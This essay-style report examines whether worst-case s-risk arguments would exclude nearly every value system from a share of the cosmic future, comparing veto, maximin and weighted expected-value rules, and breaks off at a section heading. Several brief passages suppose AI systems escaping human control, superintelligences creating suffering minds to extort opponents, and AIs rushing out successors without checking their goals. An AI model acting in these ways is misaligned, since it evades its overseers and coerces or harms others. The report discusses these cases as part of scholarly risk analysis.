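# Worst-case suffering arguments that would exclude nearly every value system from the future

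## The question of who gets a share of the future, and the argument in brief

Worst-case suffering arguments concern who should control the long-term future. They judge a set of values by the worst suffering that could result if its holders had vast resources. Almost any set of values has some small chance of leading to suffering on an astronomical scale through conflict, carelessness or error, so a rule based only on the worst case excludes nearly all of them. It usually excludes the values of the person applying it too. That person can either accept the conclusion or decide that something in the reasoning is wrong.

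### Why an early division might last

People ask which values should direct the future because the resources are very large and the time for influencing their division may be short. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, estimates that roughly 10^22 star systems are within reach. It argues against a rule of thumb from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested that people trying to do the most impartial good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent, drastic loss of its potential. Forethought objects that survival leaves too much undecided. Groups with different values may split the resources of space among themselves, perhaps in rough proportion to the power each holds when settlement begins. The future could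 then turn out anywhere between worthless and close to ideal, depending on how much each group controls.

All this matters far more if the first division lasts, and Forethought gives two reasons to think it might. First, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because digital agents can copy themselves exactly, store backups and reload old versions to check that their goals have not shifted. Second, a star system may be much easier to defend than to seize. An attacker has to cross enormous distances and hit targets light-years away, while the defender can put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy the resources the attacker wants. The paper defines "lock-in" as a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and rates lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction.

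Others are less sure. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argued that the easiest time to divide up space is before the first self-replicating probes leave, but doubted that complex digital agents could keep their goals intact for billions of years. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on how everyday values and cosmic ones might share the universe, puts its favoured division at about 5% likely and lists unenforceable contracts and easy conquest among the threats to it. *On owning galaxies* rejects the idea that shares in an AI company will one day buy moons and galaxies. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a reply to a scenario in which present wealth shapes permanent property rights in space, treats permanence as a policy choice. It proposes allocating only the first 1,000 light-years now and leaving each further 1,000-light-year shell to a later competition or civic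 process.

The case for permanence is therefore plausible but some way from proven. The worst-case argument requires only that permanence be possible, because the defensive advantage that would keep a peaceful settlement safe would also protect a cruel one. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that if defence beats attack, neighbours may be unable to stop a misguided or malevolent civilisation from creating astronomical suffering, let alone punish it. This is a reason to decide beforehand who may have any share of the future.

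### Value systems, shares and exclusion

A value system is a set of final aims, meaning things wanted for their own sake, that would guide how an agent or group uses the resources it controls. Maximising total happiness is one such aim, and so is keeping a holy city as it stands. *Stratified Utopia* uses a broader definition that includes decision procedures and opinions about how one's values ought to develop. The narrower definition leaves those out, but they still affect what happens, since two groups with identical aims could produce very different futures if one gambles and the other does not.

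A share is the part of the future's resources that a value system is allowed to direct. Groups might get their shares through trade, war, bargaining or an autocrat's decision, and a group can be satisfied with an unequal share. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a hypothetical society in which most people hold common-sense ethical views while a minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy. Each side gets a future close to the best it could have hoped for.

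Exclusion means denying a value system any share of the future, and people easily confuse it with limiting what the system's holders may do with their share. The nightwatchman proposal is a limit. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI that enforces a short code (respect other people's property, do not destroy the universe, do not create astronomical suffering) and otherwise lets settlers govern themselves. A group living under that code keeps its star systems but can't use them in a few prohibited ways. Tomasik gives a more everyday example, in which a robotics company trains its machines with an effective algorithm that causes them conscious suffering, and campaigners want to ban the algorithm. The two sides settle on a law that lets the company use it only after showing an ethics committee a clear need.

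A limit that worked perfectly would remove the danger and with it the reason for exclusion. Forethought asks for nightwatchmen with 100% reliability, and explains in a note that this means enough reliability to keep the expected number of failures, over all civilisations and the whole future, far below one. Most people would accept that standard, but it would not satisfy a rule that tolerates no chance of failure at all.

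### What counts as an s-risk

Astronomical suffering is suffering on a cosmic scale, far more than has occurred on Earth so far, and an s-risk is a risk of such suffering. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) defines s-risks slightly differently, as risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts. Here "significant" means significant relative to the expected future suffering that present choices can affect, rather than to past suffering on Earth.

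Althaus and Gloor give an example that shows how much s-risks can differ from existential risks. In it, the future already contains 10^35 happy individuals, and some event would add 10^25 unhappy ones, more than a thousand trillion times the number of people alive today. The event is an s-risk. It isn't a severe existential risk, because there is only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones and civilisation has kept nearly all of its potential. They concede that it has lost some potential in a weak sense, since the 10^25 could have been happy as well.

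Painless extinction is the opposite case, an existential catastrophe without astronomical suffering. The definition is also based on the absolute amount of suffering, which is much of what makes the worst-case argument possible. A civilisation can succeed by almost any ordinary standard, with a smaller proportion of miserable lives than any society in history, and still contain astronomical suffering because it is so big. So with a larger share of the future, a lower rate of failure is enough to produce suffering on that scale.

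### Views that give suffering priority

Whether the future in that example is good depends on how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. On a deliberately crude head count, someone who thinks one unhappy being outweighs a billion happy ones would still welcome the future of 10^35, but someone who puts the figure at a hundred billion would not.

Suffering-focused views are moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering. Knutsson and Vinding, who hold such views themselves, describe the family in a general introduction and stress that membership is a matter of degree. At the mild end are what they call weak negative views, on which happiness counts morally but reducing suffering is generally more important. Some people go further and accept a lexical threshold, a level of suffering so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. At the far end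 stands strong negative utilitarianism, which is concerned only with making the total of suffering as small as possible and gives happiness no weight of its own. (Negative utilitarianism without the "strong" also covers views on which reducing suffering matters far more than creating happiness.)

Some views in this family don't judge outcomes by totals. Knutsson and Vinding cite the philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson, who held in 1979 that it is never acceptable to benefit people with acceptable lives if doing so means someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. He meant this as a binding prohibition that takes precedence over everything else. Other authors combine a duty to minimise suffering with rights that protect life and autonomy, or give suffering priority in public policy but not in private life.

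Knutsson and Vinding's reasons focus on the victim. A person in unbearable suffering has typically not consented to it, and may judge that nothing could make up for it. Knutsson and Vinding see no victim and no emergency when nobody creates an extra happy being. The usual objection is that this goes too far. The philosopher Thomas Hurka pointed out that negative utilitarianism would have us create nothing rather than a world of billions of ecstatically happy people in which one person has a brief toothache. Knutsson and Vinding answer that rival theories have worse implications in such abstract choices, and that any real attempt to create such a world would carry serious risks. Hurka's example does seem to damage the strongest version of negative utilitarianism. It doesn't affect a view whose threshold is unbearable suffering, since a toothache falls well short of that, and such a view is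 enough to make s-risks a priority.

### From values to a rule

Deciding what to do about a small chance of suffering requires a decision rule as well as a view about how bad suffering is. To maximize expected value, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. Under maximin, one ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

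Expected value and maximin disagree in a case from *Beyond Existential Risk*. Forming a world government would cut the risk of extinction through bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would make civilisation 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. If survival without the government is worth 100 and extinction 0, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and forming it 95, so expected value favours refusal, as Forethought does. Forethought does not apply maximin to this case, but doing so illustrates the difference. The worst outcome is worth 0 without the government and 95 with it, so maximin favours forming it, and would even if the risk of extinction were one in a trillion.

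Giving priority to suffering and focusing on the worst case are therefore separate commitments. A strong negative utilitarian can use expected value, and might give a share to a value system with a tiny chance of disaster if the likely alternative was worse. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally can adopt maximin and refuse that system a share. The argument in this report draws on both commitments and runs as follows.

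1. Nearly every value system, if it controls vast resources, carries some chance of causing astronomical suffering.
2. The rule denies a share to any value system that carries such a chance.
3. The values of the person applying the rule carry such a chance too.
4. So nearly no value system may have a share, and the values of the person applying the rule are not among the exceptions.

The steps of the argument come from separate literatures. Research on s-risks supports the claim about probabilities, decision theory supplies the rule, and work on how well-intentioned projects go wrong bears on one's own values.

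Step 1 is easier to defend than it may sound. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that good values alone do not ensure good outcomes, citing factory farming, where technology has made things worse for animals. It adds that even if each route to astronomical suffering is improbable, the probability that at least one comes about may be fairly high. The nightwatchman essay argues that even a very low chance of disaster in any given star system becomes a statistical inevitability across billions of galaxies. For example, if 10^22 star systems each had an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster, we would expect about ten billion disasters.

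That calculation depends heavily on the risks being independent of each other. Forethought does regard s-risks as fairly independent between star systems, because it pictures colonies slowly drifting away from their parent civilisations. A value system that kept all its colonies alike would run fewer separate risks, but a single flaw in it would be present in every colony. One could also object that a colony that has drifted far enough no longer acts on the original values, so its cruelty can't be attributed to them. This probably makes little difference to a rule about consequences, since the colony exists because of the original grant of a share.

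The rule in step 2 can be more or less strict. The strictest version is a veto, which excludes a value system if there is any chance that it would lead to worst-case suffering. Maximin can give the same result, and expected value can come close if suffering is given enough weight relative to happiness.

Steps 1 and 2 would already leave almost nobody with a share. Step 3 addresses the natural objection that the danger lies in other people's values. Caring about suffering does not exempt a value system, and it may even attract one kind of harm, because in a conflict, a faction that lacks compassion can pressure a compassionate one by threatening to cause suffering.

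The argument depends heavily on what "some chance" means. If it means only that the outcome is logically possible, then step 1 is trivially true, and a veto would forbid anyone from ever doing anything with a star. Most people would readily reject that conclusion. The version worth taking seriously relies on probabilities that a careful person would actually assign, however small, because they can see how a value system with vast resources might end in astronomical suffering.

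## How a value system with vast resources could cause astronomical suffering

The claim that nearly every value system carries some chance of causing astronomical suffering comes in three strengths. The weakest is that the chance is not zero. A stronger version is that it is not negligible, meaning that a sensible person would take it into account when dividing up the future. The strongest is that it is large, say one in ten or more. It is easy to argue for the weakest version and then treat the others as established.

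### Why the chance is not zero, and why that says little

Many philosophers refuse to give probability zero to any coherent possibility, a principle known as regularity. Their main reason is that a person who starts at zero can never change their mind, however strong the evidence. Under Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence is its earlier probability multiplied by a factor that reflects how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid zeros Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Another argument is that someone who gives an event probability zero should be willing to bet everything they own against it to win a penny, and hardly anyone would make that bet about what their descendants will be like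 in a billion years.

The principle has exceptions. If a dart lands at random on a board, standard probability theory gives each exact point a probability of zero, although the dart has to land somewhere. But a value system could lead to astronomical suffering through a vast range of possible histories, not just one, so we can accept that the probability of such suffering is above zero for nearly any set of aims.

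We can learn almost nothing from this about how worried to be. By the same reasoning, there is a positive probability that a value system will use its share to prevent suffering that nobody else could have prevented. Fantasies get a positive probability too. Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, asks why people who worry about weapons that destroy galaxies don't also count on a device that emits "rays of peace" and pacifies everyone in range. The size of space doesn't necessarily make a disaster likely either. If the chance per star system is 10^-40, which satisfies the principle just as well as one in a trillion, the probability of even one disaster among 10^22 independent systems is about one in a billion billion.

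*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), a blog essay on the dangers of colonising space, argues that we need clearer standards for how plausible a possibility must be before we take it seriously, and that minimal plausibility is not enough. Meeting such a standard requires explaining how the suffering would come about.

### Suffering as an aim

Suffering could be astronomical even if only a tiny fraction of minds suffered. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a trillion of those minds lived in agony, that would be ten trillion beings, more than eighty times the number of humans ever born. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars.

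Few people want others to suffer regardless of what they have done. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* points out that sadism tends to accompany psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, so people who enjoy cruelty may be better than most at manipulating others and more eager to gain power. Retribution is a much more common motive. Many people think that those who break fundamental moral rules deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter or reform them.

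A religion that endorses eternal punishment could cause astronomical suffering if its followers decided to inflict the punishment themselves instead of leaving it to God. At present a torturer's victim eventually dies, but Sotala and Gloor suggest that advanced technology could keep criminals and others deemed undesirable alive and in torment indefinitely. To illustrate with invented numbers, a billion people punished for a billion years each would undergo 10^18 years of torment, more than a hundred thousand times all the years that humans have lived so far. Most believers would probably refuse to inflict such punishment, so the chance may well be small. But it's harder to call it negligible over billions of years, especially as the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that retributive values have been too persistent through history to be a fluke.

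Liberal pluralists want people to be free to follow their own ideas of a good life. They don't aim to cause suffering, but they may give resources to people who do. Sotala and Gloor imagine that the builders of the first superintelligence tell it to give everyone then alive a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. They think this would practically guarantee widespread cruelty by some of the owners. If one in a million of eight billion owners enjoyed inflicting pain, those people would own 8,000 planets or galaxies.

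Most liberals would object that freedom has never included the freedom to torture, and a pluralism that protects everyone inside each territory does look far safer. But its supporters still have to decide which beings count as someone to protect. In an ordinary computer game, a player may kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents, and nobody minds because the opponents feel nothing. Sotala and Gloor worry about later games in which the opponents do feel.

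### Suffering as a tool

An agent with no interest in cruelty might still create suffering because it is useful. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a civilisation that simulates the evolution of many kinds of life to learn what other civilisations are like and avoid dangerous encounters with them. If the simulations were detailed enough, the simulated animals might be conscious, and they would starve and be killed by predators generation after generation. Removing the suffering could make the results less accurate or take more time than the civilisation wanted to spend. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) adds that AIs preparing for war might simulate huge numbers of battles for a similar reason.

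Suffering could also occur in sentient subroutines, parts of a larger program that do a particular job and can feel. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour. Sotala and Gloor argue that an AI designing robot workers or software agents might therefore use pain wherever it was the most efficient means of control. They also suggest that happiness might not come with it. On the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses such as fleeing or fighting, while positive emotions lead to open-ended activities like play, through which individuals build skills, friendships and other resources of their own. An AI that wanted obedient workers would have good reason to make them feel fear but little reason to make them playful.

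An agent that wants only paperclips could cause astronomical suffering. This paperclip maximiser is a standard thought experiment about an AI that pursues a pointless goal without limit. Tomasik argues that any such agent clever enough to defeat humanity would also do science, and would need mines, factories and many robots to run them. It might experiment on sentient creatures and run suffering subroutines, since its goal gives it no reason not to. Tomasik is unsure whether it would cause more suffering than an AI with humane values. Cirkovic doubts that a paperclip maximiser would get far, because an agent that maximised spaceships would beat it in any realistic contest. He may be right, but a spaceship maximiser would also need workers, so the same concern about suffering would apply to it.

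Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, care about the workers' pain, but they also care about delay. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in colonising space loses 10^14 potential lives, or about 3 × 10^21 a year. If robots capable of suffering were ready to leave now, and painless ones would take another year to develop, a classical utilitarian who counted one miserable robot the same as one lost happy life would launch the suffering robots as long as there were fewer than 3 × 10^21 of them. The example is artificial, and the colonists could switch to a painless design later, but it shows how someone who gives suffering its full weight could still choose an astronomical amount of it to avoid a year's delay.

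All of this depends on which computations can suffer, which nobody knows. If suffering requires a special kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, it may be fairly rare. But if very simple learning algorithms can suffer, an indifferent agent could create an enormous amount of suffering by accident.

### Suffering as a side effect

Even a value system as seemingly harmless as nature preservation could cause astronomical suffering, because some people who love nature want much more of it. Marshall Savage's book *The Millennial Project* (1994), which Tomasik quotes disapprovingly, urged humanity to carry life from star to star and called refusal a crime. Many wild animals die painfully soon after birth, and predators or disease kill many of the rest. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, if settlers seeded other planets with life and did nothing to protect the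 animals, each planet would on average repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history. People who value undisturbed nature for its own sake would have a reason not to intervene, and they wouldn't accept happy digital minds as a substitute.

Tomasik thinks that making planets habitable would take at least thousands of years, and he expects digital minds, which don't need habitable planets, to exist by then. He sees more long-term danger in sending small capsules of life to other worlds, which is relatively easy. A preservationist who only wanted existing ecosystems left alone would have no reason to do either. That person might still leave animals on other planets to suffer, and anyone applying a strict worst-case rule would have to decide whether this counts as causing suffering or only allowing it.

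Ordinary values can have similar effects. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and Veldran (2026) warn about powerful AI that escapes human control but still follows society's present values. In their scenarios, it expands factory farming, spreads wild-animal suffering and creates suffering digital minds as a by-product of other work. Factory farming is the most persuasive example because it has already happened. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, people killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat in the 1970s and about 70 billion by 2020. Hardly any of these people wanted the animals to suffer.

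The usual reply is that people are "not evil, just lazy", as Ben West put it in 2017. If lab-grown meat becomes cheaper than farmed meat, factory farming should end without anyone becoming kinder. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) makes a similar case and adds that raising cows, pigs and chickens in a space colony would be impractical. This reply is quite convincing about meat, but as a general defence it works only where the painless method is also the convenient one, which isn't guaranteed for digital workers or scientific simulations.

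### Conflict and threats

War has caused huge suffering on Earth, and Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, argued in 2018 that it would be far worse in space. As Philosophical Disquisitions reconstructs it, the argument starts with Thomas Hobbes's view that people without a government fight out of competition, fear and the desire for a fearsome reputation, and that only a powerful state can keep the peace. Torres thinks no such state could govern interstellar space. Colonies would turn into separate species with different emotions, the distances would prevent them from building common institutions, and weapons that could reach across the galaxy would undermine deterrence. Torres therefore recommended delaying colonisation for as long as possible.

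The blog notes that this shows only that people could not rule out a catastrophic war. It also suggests that isolation probably makes war less likely, since colonies 200 light years apart that share no resources have little to fight about. Cirkovic's published reply to Torres is more scathing. He calculates that pulling the stars of the Milky Way apart would take as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns, and would last tens or hundreds of millions of years, giving the other side plenty of warning. Like Forethought, he thinks defence would be much easier than attack, and that billions of undefended stars would still be available to claim. He also expects post-biological minds to lose the aggression that natural selection gave humans. While Torres fears diversity, Cirkovic blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity.

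Cirkovic's points about energy and logistics seem strong. His point about aggression is weaker, because agents with incompatible goals can have reasons to fight without any inherited aggression. He acknowledges this but puts the burden of proof on Torres. His reply also deals mainly with conquest, but a group can create suffering inside its own borders.

A value system with vast resources might cause astronomical suffering as a threat. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence that creates large numbers of suffering minds to extort concessions from an opponent who cares about them. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that AIs which fail to reach a compromise might do something similar even if none of them wants anyone to suffer. Carrying out the threat would leave every party worse off, so they would all have an incentive to avoid it. Human governments have the same incentive to avoid wars,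 and sometimes fight them anyway. Almost any value system could be involved in such a conflict, since having peaceful aims doesn't stop an agent from being threatened.

### Changing values and unforeseen causes

Every route so far assumes that a value system's holders keep their original aims, which may be difficult. Gottlieb reports an estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that governments reach their limit when a message takes about three months to arrive. A message to the nearest star would take more than four years. An AI might also have trouble preserving its aims. Tomasik mentions a suggestion by the researcher Caspar Oesterheld that an AI that expected competition from extraterrestrials could rush to build more powerful successors before checking that they shared its goals.

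Competition could then favour aims that nobody chose. Bostrom pointed out that anxious or unhappy minds might be the most productive workers, in which case colonies that relied on them would outgrow the others. The economist Robin Hanson expects digital workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor observe that his forecast depends on economic pressure happening to favour wellbeing. One could try to prevent drift by having an AI hold the original aims fixed, but that would also preserve any mistakes in them, including a near miss, where a slightly flawed attempt to realise good values ends worse than no attempt.

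Tomasik finds it plausible that an unforeseen discovery in physics, neuroscience or philosophy will matter more than all the known causes of astronomical suffering. If people stumbled on a vast new source of computing power, for instance, he expects most of them would use it to run many more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. Unforeseen discoveries could also help reduce suffering. Tomasik gives perhaps a 10% chance that he would, after enough reflection, see suffering in basic physical processes throughout the universe, and an advanced civilisation might be able to re-engineer those processes to reduce it. Unknown causes are a good reason not to declare a value system safe just because it has passed a check for the known ones. They help much less in comparing value systems, because they apply to all of them.

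### How likely is it?

Tomasik estimates that if humans or their descendants colonise space, there is about a 70% chance that they will cause more suffering than they reduce, and about a 30% chance of the opposite. He counts only total suffering, leaving out happiness and everything else that people value. He also ignores any compromise in which colonisers agree to take precautions in return for support. He reached these figures by judgement, weighing the ways colonisation could increase suffering against ways it could reduce it, such as missions to rescue suffering animals on other planets.

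Even if Tomasik's 70% estimate is right, it is not the probability of an s-risk, because it could include a galaxy full of people with wonderful lives and occasional headaches. As Gottlieb says, colonisation trivially increases suffering by increasing the number of beings who can suffer, since hardly any life is free of it. Gottlieb would reserve the term "astronomical suffering" for futures in which lives are, on the whole, vastly worse than they would otherwise have been. That definition is too narrow, because it would exclude a mostly happy future containing 10^25 people in agony. But Gottlieb is surely right that minor suffering in good lives shouldn't count as astronomical suffering, and Tomasik's estimate doesn't separate it from agony.

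The most thorough optimistic case is Brauner and Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). They expect future people to be more intelligent than us, to have better conditions for moral reflection, and so to develop a concern for others that we would endorse if we reflected too, along with the technology to act on it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expect the powerful to aim at welfare more often than misery when deliberately shaping the lives of the powerless. In a rough estimate of whether humanity would relieve more suffering in the universe than it created, they assume that future agents will devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic goals as to anti-altruistic ones.

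Lowering that ratio to 10 to 1 and keeping the other steps reverses the estimate. It's also risky to assume that altruistic effort reduces suffering. Someone who sincerely wants to fill the galaxy with life is an altruist by most standards, but would increase suffering along with everything else. Groups that want more life will probably outgrow groups that don't. Past moral progress is only limited comfort. A forecaster in 1921 who expected people to become more humane would have been right in many ways, but would have missed the rise of factory farming.

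Good futures may also be harder to achieve than bad ones. Sotala and Gloor invoke the "Anna Karenina principle", which holds that success requires many things to go right, so a single mismatch can cause failure. If the things people value are complex and pain is simple, a future that falls short of the ideal could contain little of value and still a great deal of suffering. Carl Shulman, by contrast, suggests that if civilisations spend some of their resources on producing pleasure or pain as efficiently as possible, even a slight bias towards benevolence would result in more pleasure than pain overall. Sotala and Gloor think this makes a mostly miserable future less likely, but point out that the ability to mass-produce pain would also make extortion more dangerous.

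Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask whether the future is good in expectation, when happiness can make up for suffering. Even if their answer is right, there could still be a 1% chance of astronomical suffering, which few people would call negligible. The known routes to such suffering seem enough to justify that level of concern about value systems that would create or govern enormous numbers of minds. The case for a large chance is much weaker, and it varies with the value system. A regime committed to endless punishment is more dangerous than a pluralism that protects everyone. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to reduce s-risks, considers the worst of them much less likely than human extinction. Its general reasons for doubt include the lack of direct evidence and the fact that most agents want something other than suffering.

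Tomasik says in *Omelas and Space Colonization* that people can reduce the probability of a dystopian future but can never get it low enough. Listing the ways such a future could come about cannot settle whether he is right, because what counts as low enough depends on how much risk of suffering one will accept for the sake of other things.

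## How maximin and heavy suffering weights lead to exclusion

Decision rules differ in how large a chance of astronomical suffering they allow. To compare them, suppose someone has to decide what happens to a large empty region of space, and four value systems are candidates for it. Each has a 50% chance of a good outcome worth +M, where M is an enormous amount of value, and a small chance, p, of a catastrophe worth −M. Otherwise the outcome is worth 0, the same as leaving the region empty.

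The candidates differ only in p, which is 1 in 100 for A, 1 in 10,000 for B, 1 in a million for C and 1 in 100 million for D. C represents the decision-maker's own values. These figures are hypothetical.

Ordinary expected value favors admitting all four. A's score is half of M minus a hundredth of M, or 0.49M, and the others come even closer to 0.5M. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally and isn't averse to risk would therefore rather give the region to A, the most dangerous candidate, than leave it empty. Small probabilities lead to exclusion only under a different rule or if suffering counts more heavily.

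### The veto rule

All four candidates have some chance of causing astronomical suffering, so under the veto rule nobody gets the region. D fails even though it is a million times safer than A, and it would still fail if its chance of a good outcome were 99% instead of 50%.

Some philosophers make arguments about rights that resemble a veto. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes Simon Caney's argument for strict measures against climate change. Caney holds that human rights are too fundamental to discount, so if one policy could plausibly lead to serious violations and another could not, we must choose the safe one, however unlikely the violations are. He adds that the rich would get almost all the benefit of taking risks with the climate, while poor countries would bear most of the danger. Applied to future victims of torture, this argument comes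 close to a veto. But it covers only plausible violations, and it works only if some policy avoids them.

A veto gives no guidance if every option carries a risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this problem for what he called the strong precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment. Regulation can cause harm too, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating. Defenders of precaution answer that most versions apply only to severe harms, and that one course of action is usually much more dangerous than the other. A veto on astronomical suffering is already limited to severe harm, but its supporters can't appeal to relative danger, because a veto treats a chance of one in 100 million the same as a chance of one in 100. If the empty region had a tiny chance of falling into the hands of torturers,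 the veto would forbid leaving it empty too.

### Maximin and the empty region

Maximin gives the same verdict as the veto in this example, but for a different reason. The worst outcome under each of the four value systems is −M, while the worst outcome in an empty region is 0, so someone using maximin leaves the region empty.

Now suppose this is impossible, because probes are already on their way and somebody will control the region whatever happens. The veto still forbids all four. Under maximin they tie, since their worst outcomes are equally bad. Maximin cannot rule them all out, because it only compares options, and at least one option on any short list has a worst outcome no worse than the others'.

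*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that give viruses new abilities, includes a hypothetical choice about whether to do research on the H5N1 bird flu virus. At worst, the research leads to 2.5 billion deaths, while refraining from it leads to 100 million. Maximin favours refraining because its worst outcome is less bad, but a rule against any option with a chance of leading to at least 100 million deaths would forbid both.

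One could try to break a tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes. The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, favoured a rule of this kind for comparing societies, as the economist John Harsanyi explains in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). If the worst-off people in two societies are equally badly off, we compare the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on. This doesn't break the tie between the four value systems, because they all have the same three possible outcomes (−M, 0 and +M). They differ only in their probabilities, which play no part in maximin.

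Ignoring probabilities has other odd results. Suppose we split the region equally among A, B, C and D, and their failures are independent. The probability that all four quarters fail is only 10^-20, but the total would be −M if they did, so under maximin this split is no better than giving the whole region to A. Or suppose that D's catastrophe would be 1% worse than A's. Maximin would rank A above D, although A's catastrophe is a million times more likely.

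Excluding nearly every value system therefore requires either a veto or an empty alternative. Häyry (2004), in *A rational cure for prereproductive stress syndrome*, used a similar argument to conclude that human reproduction is arguably both irrational and immoral. A child's life can always turn out terribly, while not having the child harms nobody and so has a value of zero, so the worst case is better without the child. Childlessness plays the same role here as the empty region. Maximin would not help a couple who had already decided to have a child and were only choosing when, because a terrible life is possible whenever the child is born. Häyry's practical advice is only to tell people who seek help before conceiving that it is all right not to have children.

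### Harsanyi's objection to maximin

Harsanyi thought nobody could live by maximin. He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, one tedious and badly paid in New York, the other interesting and well paid in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. The worst case in New York is a poor job and the worst case in Chicago is death, so maximin requires the New Yorker to stay, however safe the plane and however good the job. By the same reasoning, nobody could cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. Harsanyi thought the basic trouble was that people who follow maximin let possible disasters determine everything they do, however unlikely they think those disasters are.

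Rawls himself agreed that maximin is not a good guide in general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. He recommended it only when three conditions all hold: probabilities are very hard to estimate, the safest option guarantees an acceptable outcome and one cares little about gaining more, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes.

Dividing up space meets some of these conditions. Nobody can reliably estimate p for a real value system, and a region full of torture would be unacceptable on almost any view. The choice might also be irreversible, which Rawls thought important. But an empty region is an acceptable minimum only to someone who cares little about the happiness it could have contained. A classical utilitarian would consider it an enormous loss.

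Maximin is therefore a reasonable rule here mainly for people who already hold a strongly suffering-focused view, and they could reach the same result by maximising expected value with a heavy weight on suffering. This fits Harsanyi's claim that maximin leads to sensible decisions only where maximising expected utility would do about as well. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who adapted Rawls's conditions for environmental policy, also requires the possible outcomes to be realistic. His version would disregard catastrophes that we consider only because we can't give them a probability of exactly zero.

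*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for paying special attention to bad outcomes. One is that we may be unable to assign sharp probabilities and should then decide pessimistically. The other is risk aversion, on which worse outcomes may deserve more attention even when we know how likely they are. Since the example supplies exact probabilities, only risk aversion could justify leaving the region empty. It needn't be as extreme as maximin, and Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows for more moderate versions.

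### How heavy the suffering weight must be

A suffering weight, w, is the number we multiply suffering by before subtracting it from happiness. A value system in the example scores 0.5M − w × p × M, which is above zero only when w is less than 0.5/p. M cancels out, so the limit is the same for a planet as for a cluster of galaxies.

| Value system | Chance of catastrophe (p) | Fails when w exceeds |
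|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 | 50 |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 |
| C (one's own) | 1 in a million | 500,000 |
| D | 1 in 100 million | 50 million |

With a weight of 10, all four pass. With a weight of 1,000, A scores −9.5M and fails, and with a weight of 100,000, B fails too. At a million, C scores −0.5M, so the decision-maker would rather leave the region empty than let their own values govern it. D still passes with a score of 0.49M, but it also fails above 50 million.

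Someone who keeps raising the weight on suffering excludes the more dangerous strangers first, then their own side, and finally the safest candidate. For any weight between 500,000 and 50 million, they should want the region to go to D.

These weights are high, but some people's moral views would support them. A person who thinks one miserable life outweighs a billion happy ones gives suffering a weight of a billion, on a crude head count. That weight excludes all four candidates. A fifth with the same chance of a good outcome could pass only if its chance of catastrophe were below one in two billion. People who give suffering no special priority could get similar results if they thought the catastrophe would be much larger than the good outcome. A worst case of −1,000M with a weight of 1 has the same effect as a worst case of −M with a weight of 1,000.

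The highest suffering weight at which a value system passes is its chance of a good outcome divided by its chance of a catastrophe, so safety alone doesn't decide which systems pass. The example assumes that all the systems have the same chance of a good outcome. If D were so cautious that its chance of a good outcome was 1 in 10,000, it would fail at any weight above 10,000, a much lower limit than C's.

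When somebody has to have the region, even a very heavy weight on suffering differs from a veto. At a weight of 100 million, D scores −0.5M, C −99.5M, and A almost −1,000,000M. All three are worse than an empty region, but D is clearly the least bad. A negative utilitarian who uses expected value can therefore choose D, which the veto forbids and maximin ties with the others.

The weakness of the weighted rule is that its verdicts depend on probabilities nobody can measure. With a weight of a million, a value system passes if its chance of catastrophe is 1 in 3 million and fails if it is 1 in a million. No method of studying political movements or moral philosophies could tell these probabilities apart. Two people with the same values might therefore exclude quite different groups because their guesses differ slightly, and each could easily guess in favour of their own side.

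### Thresholds that no happiness can outweigh

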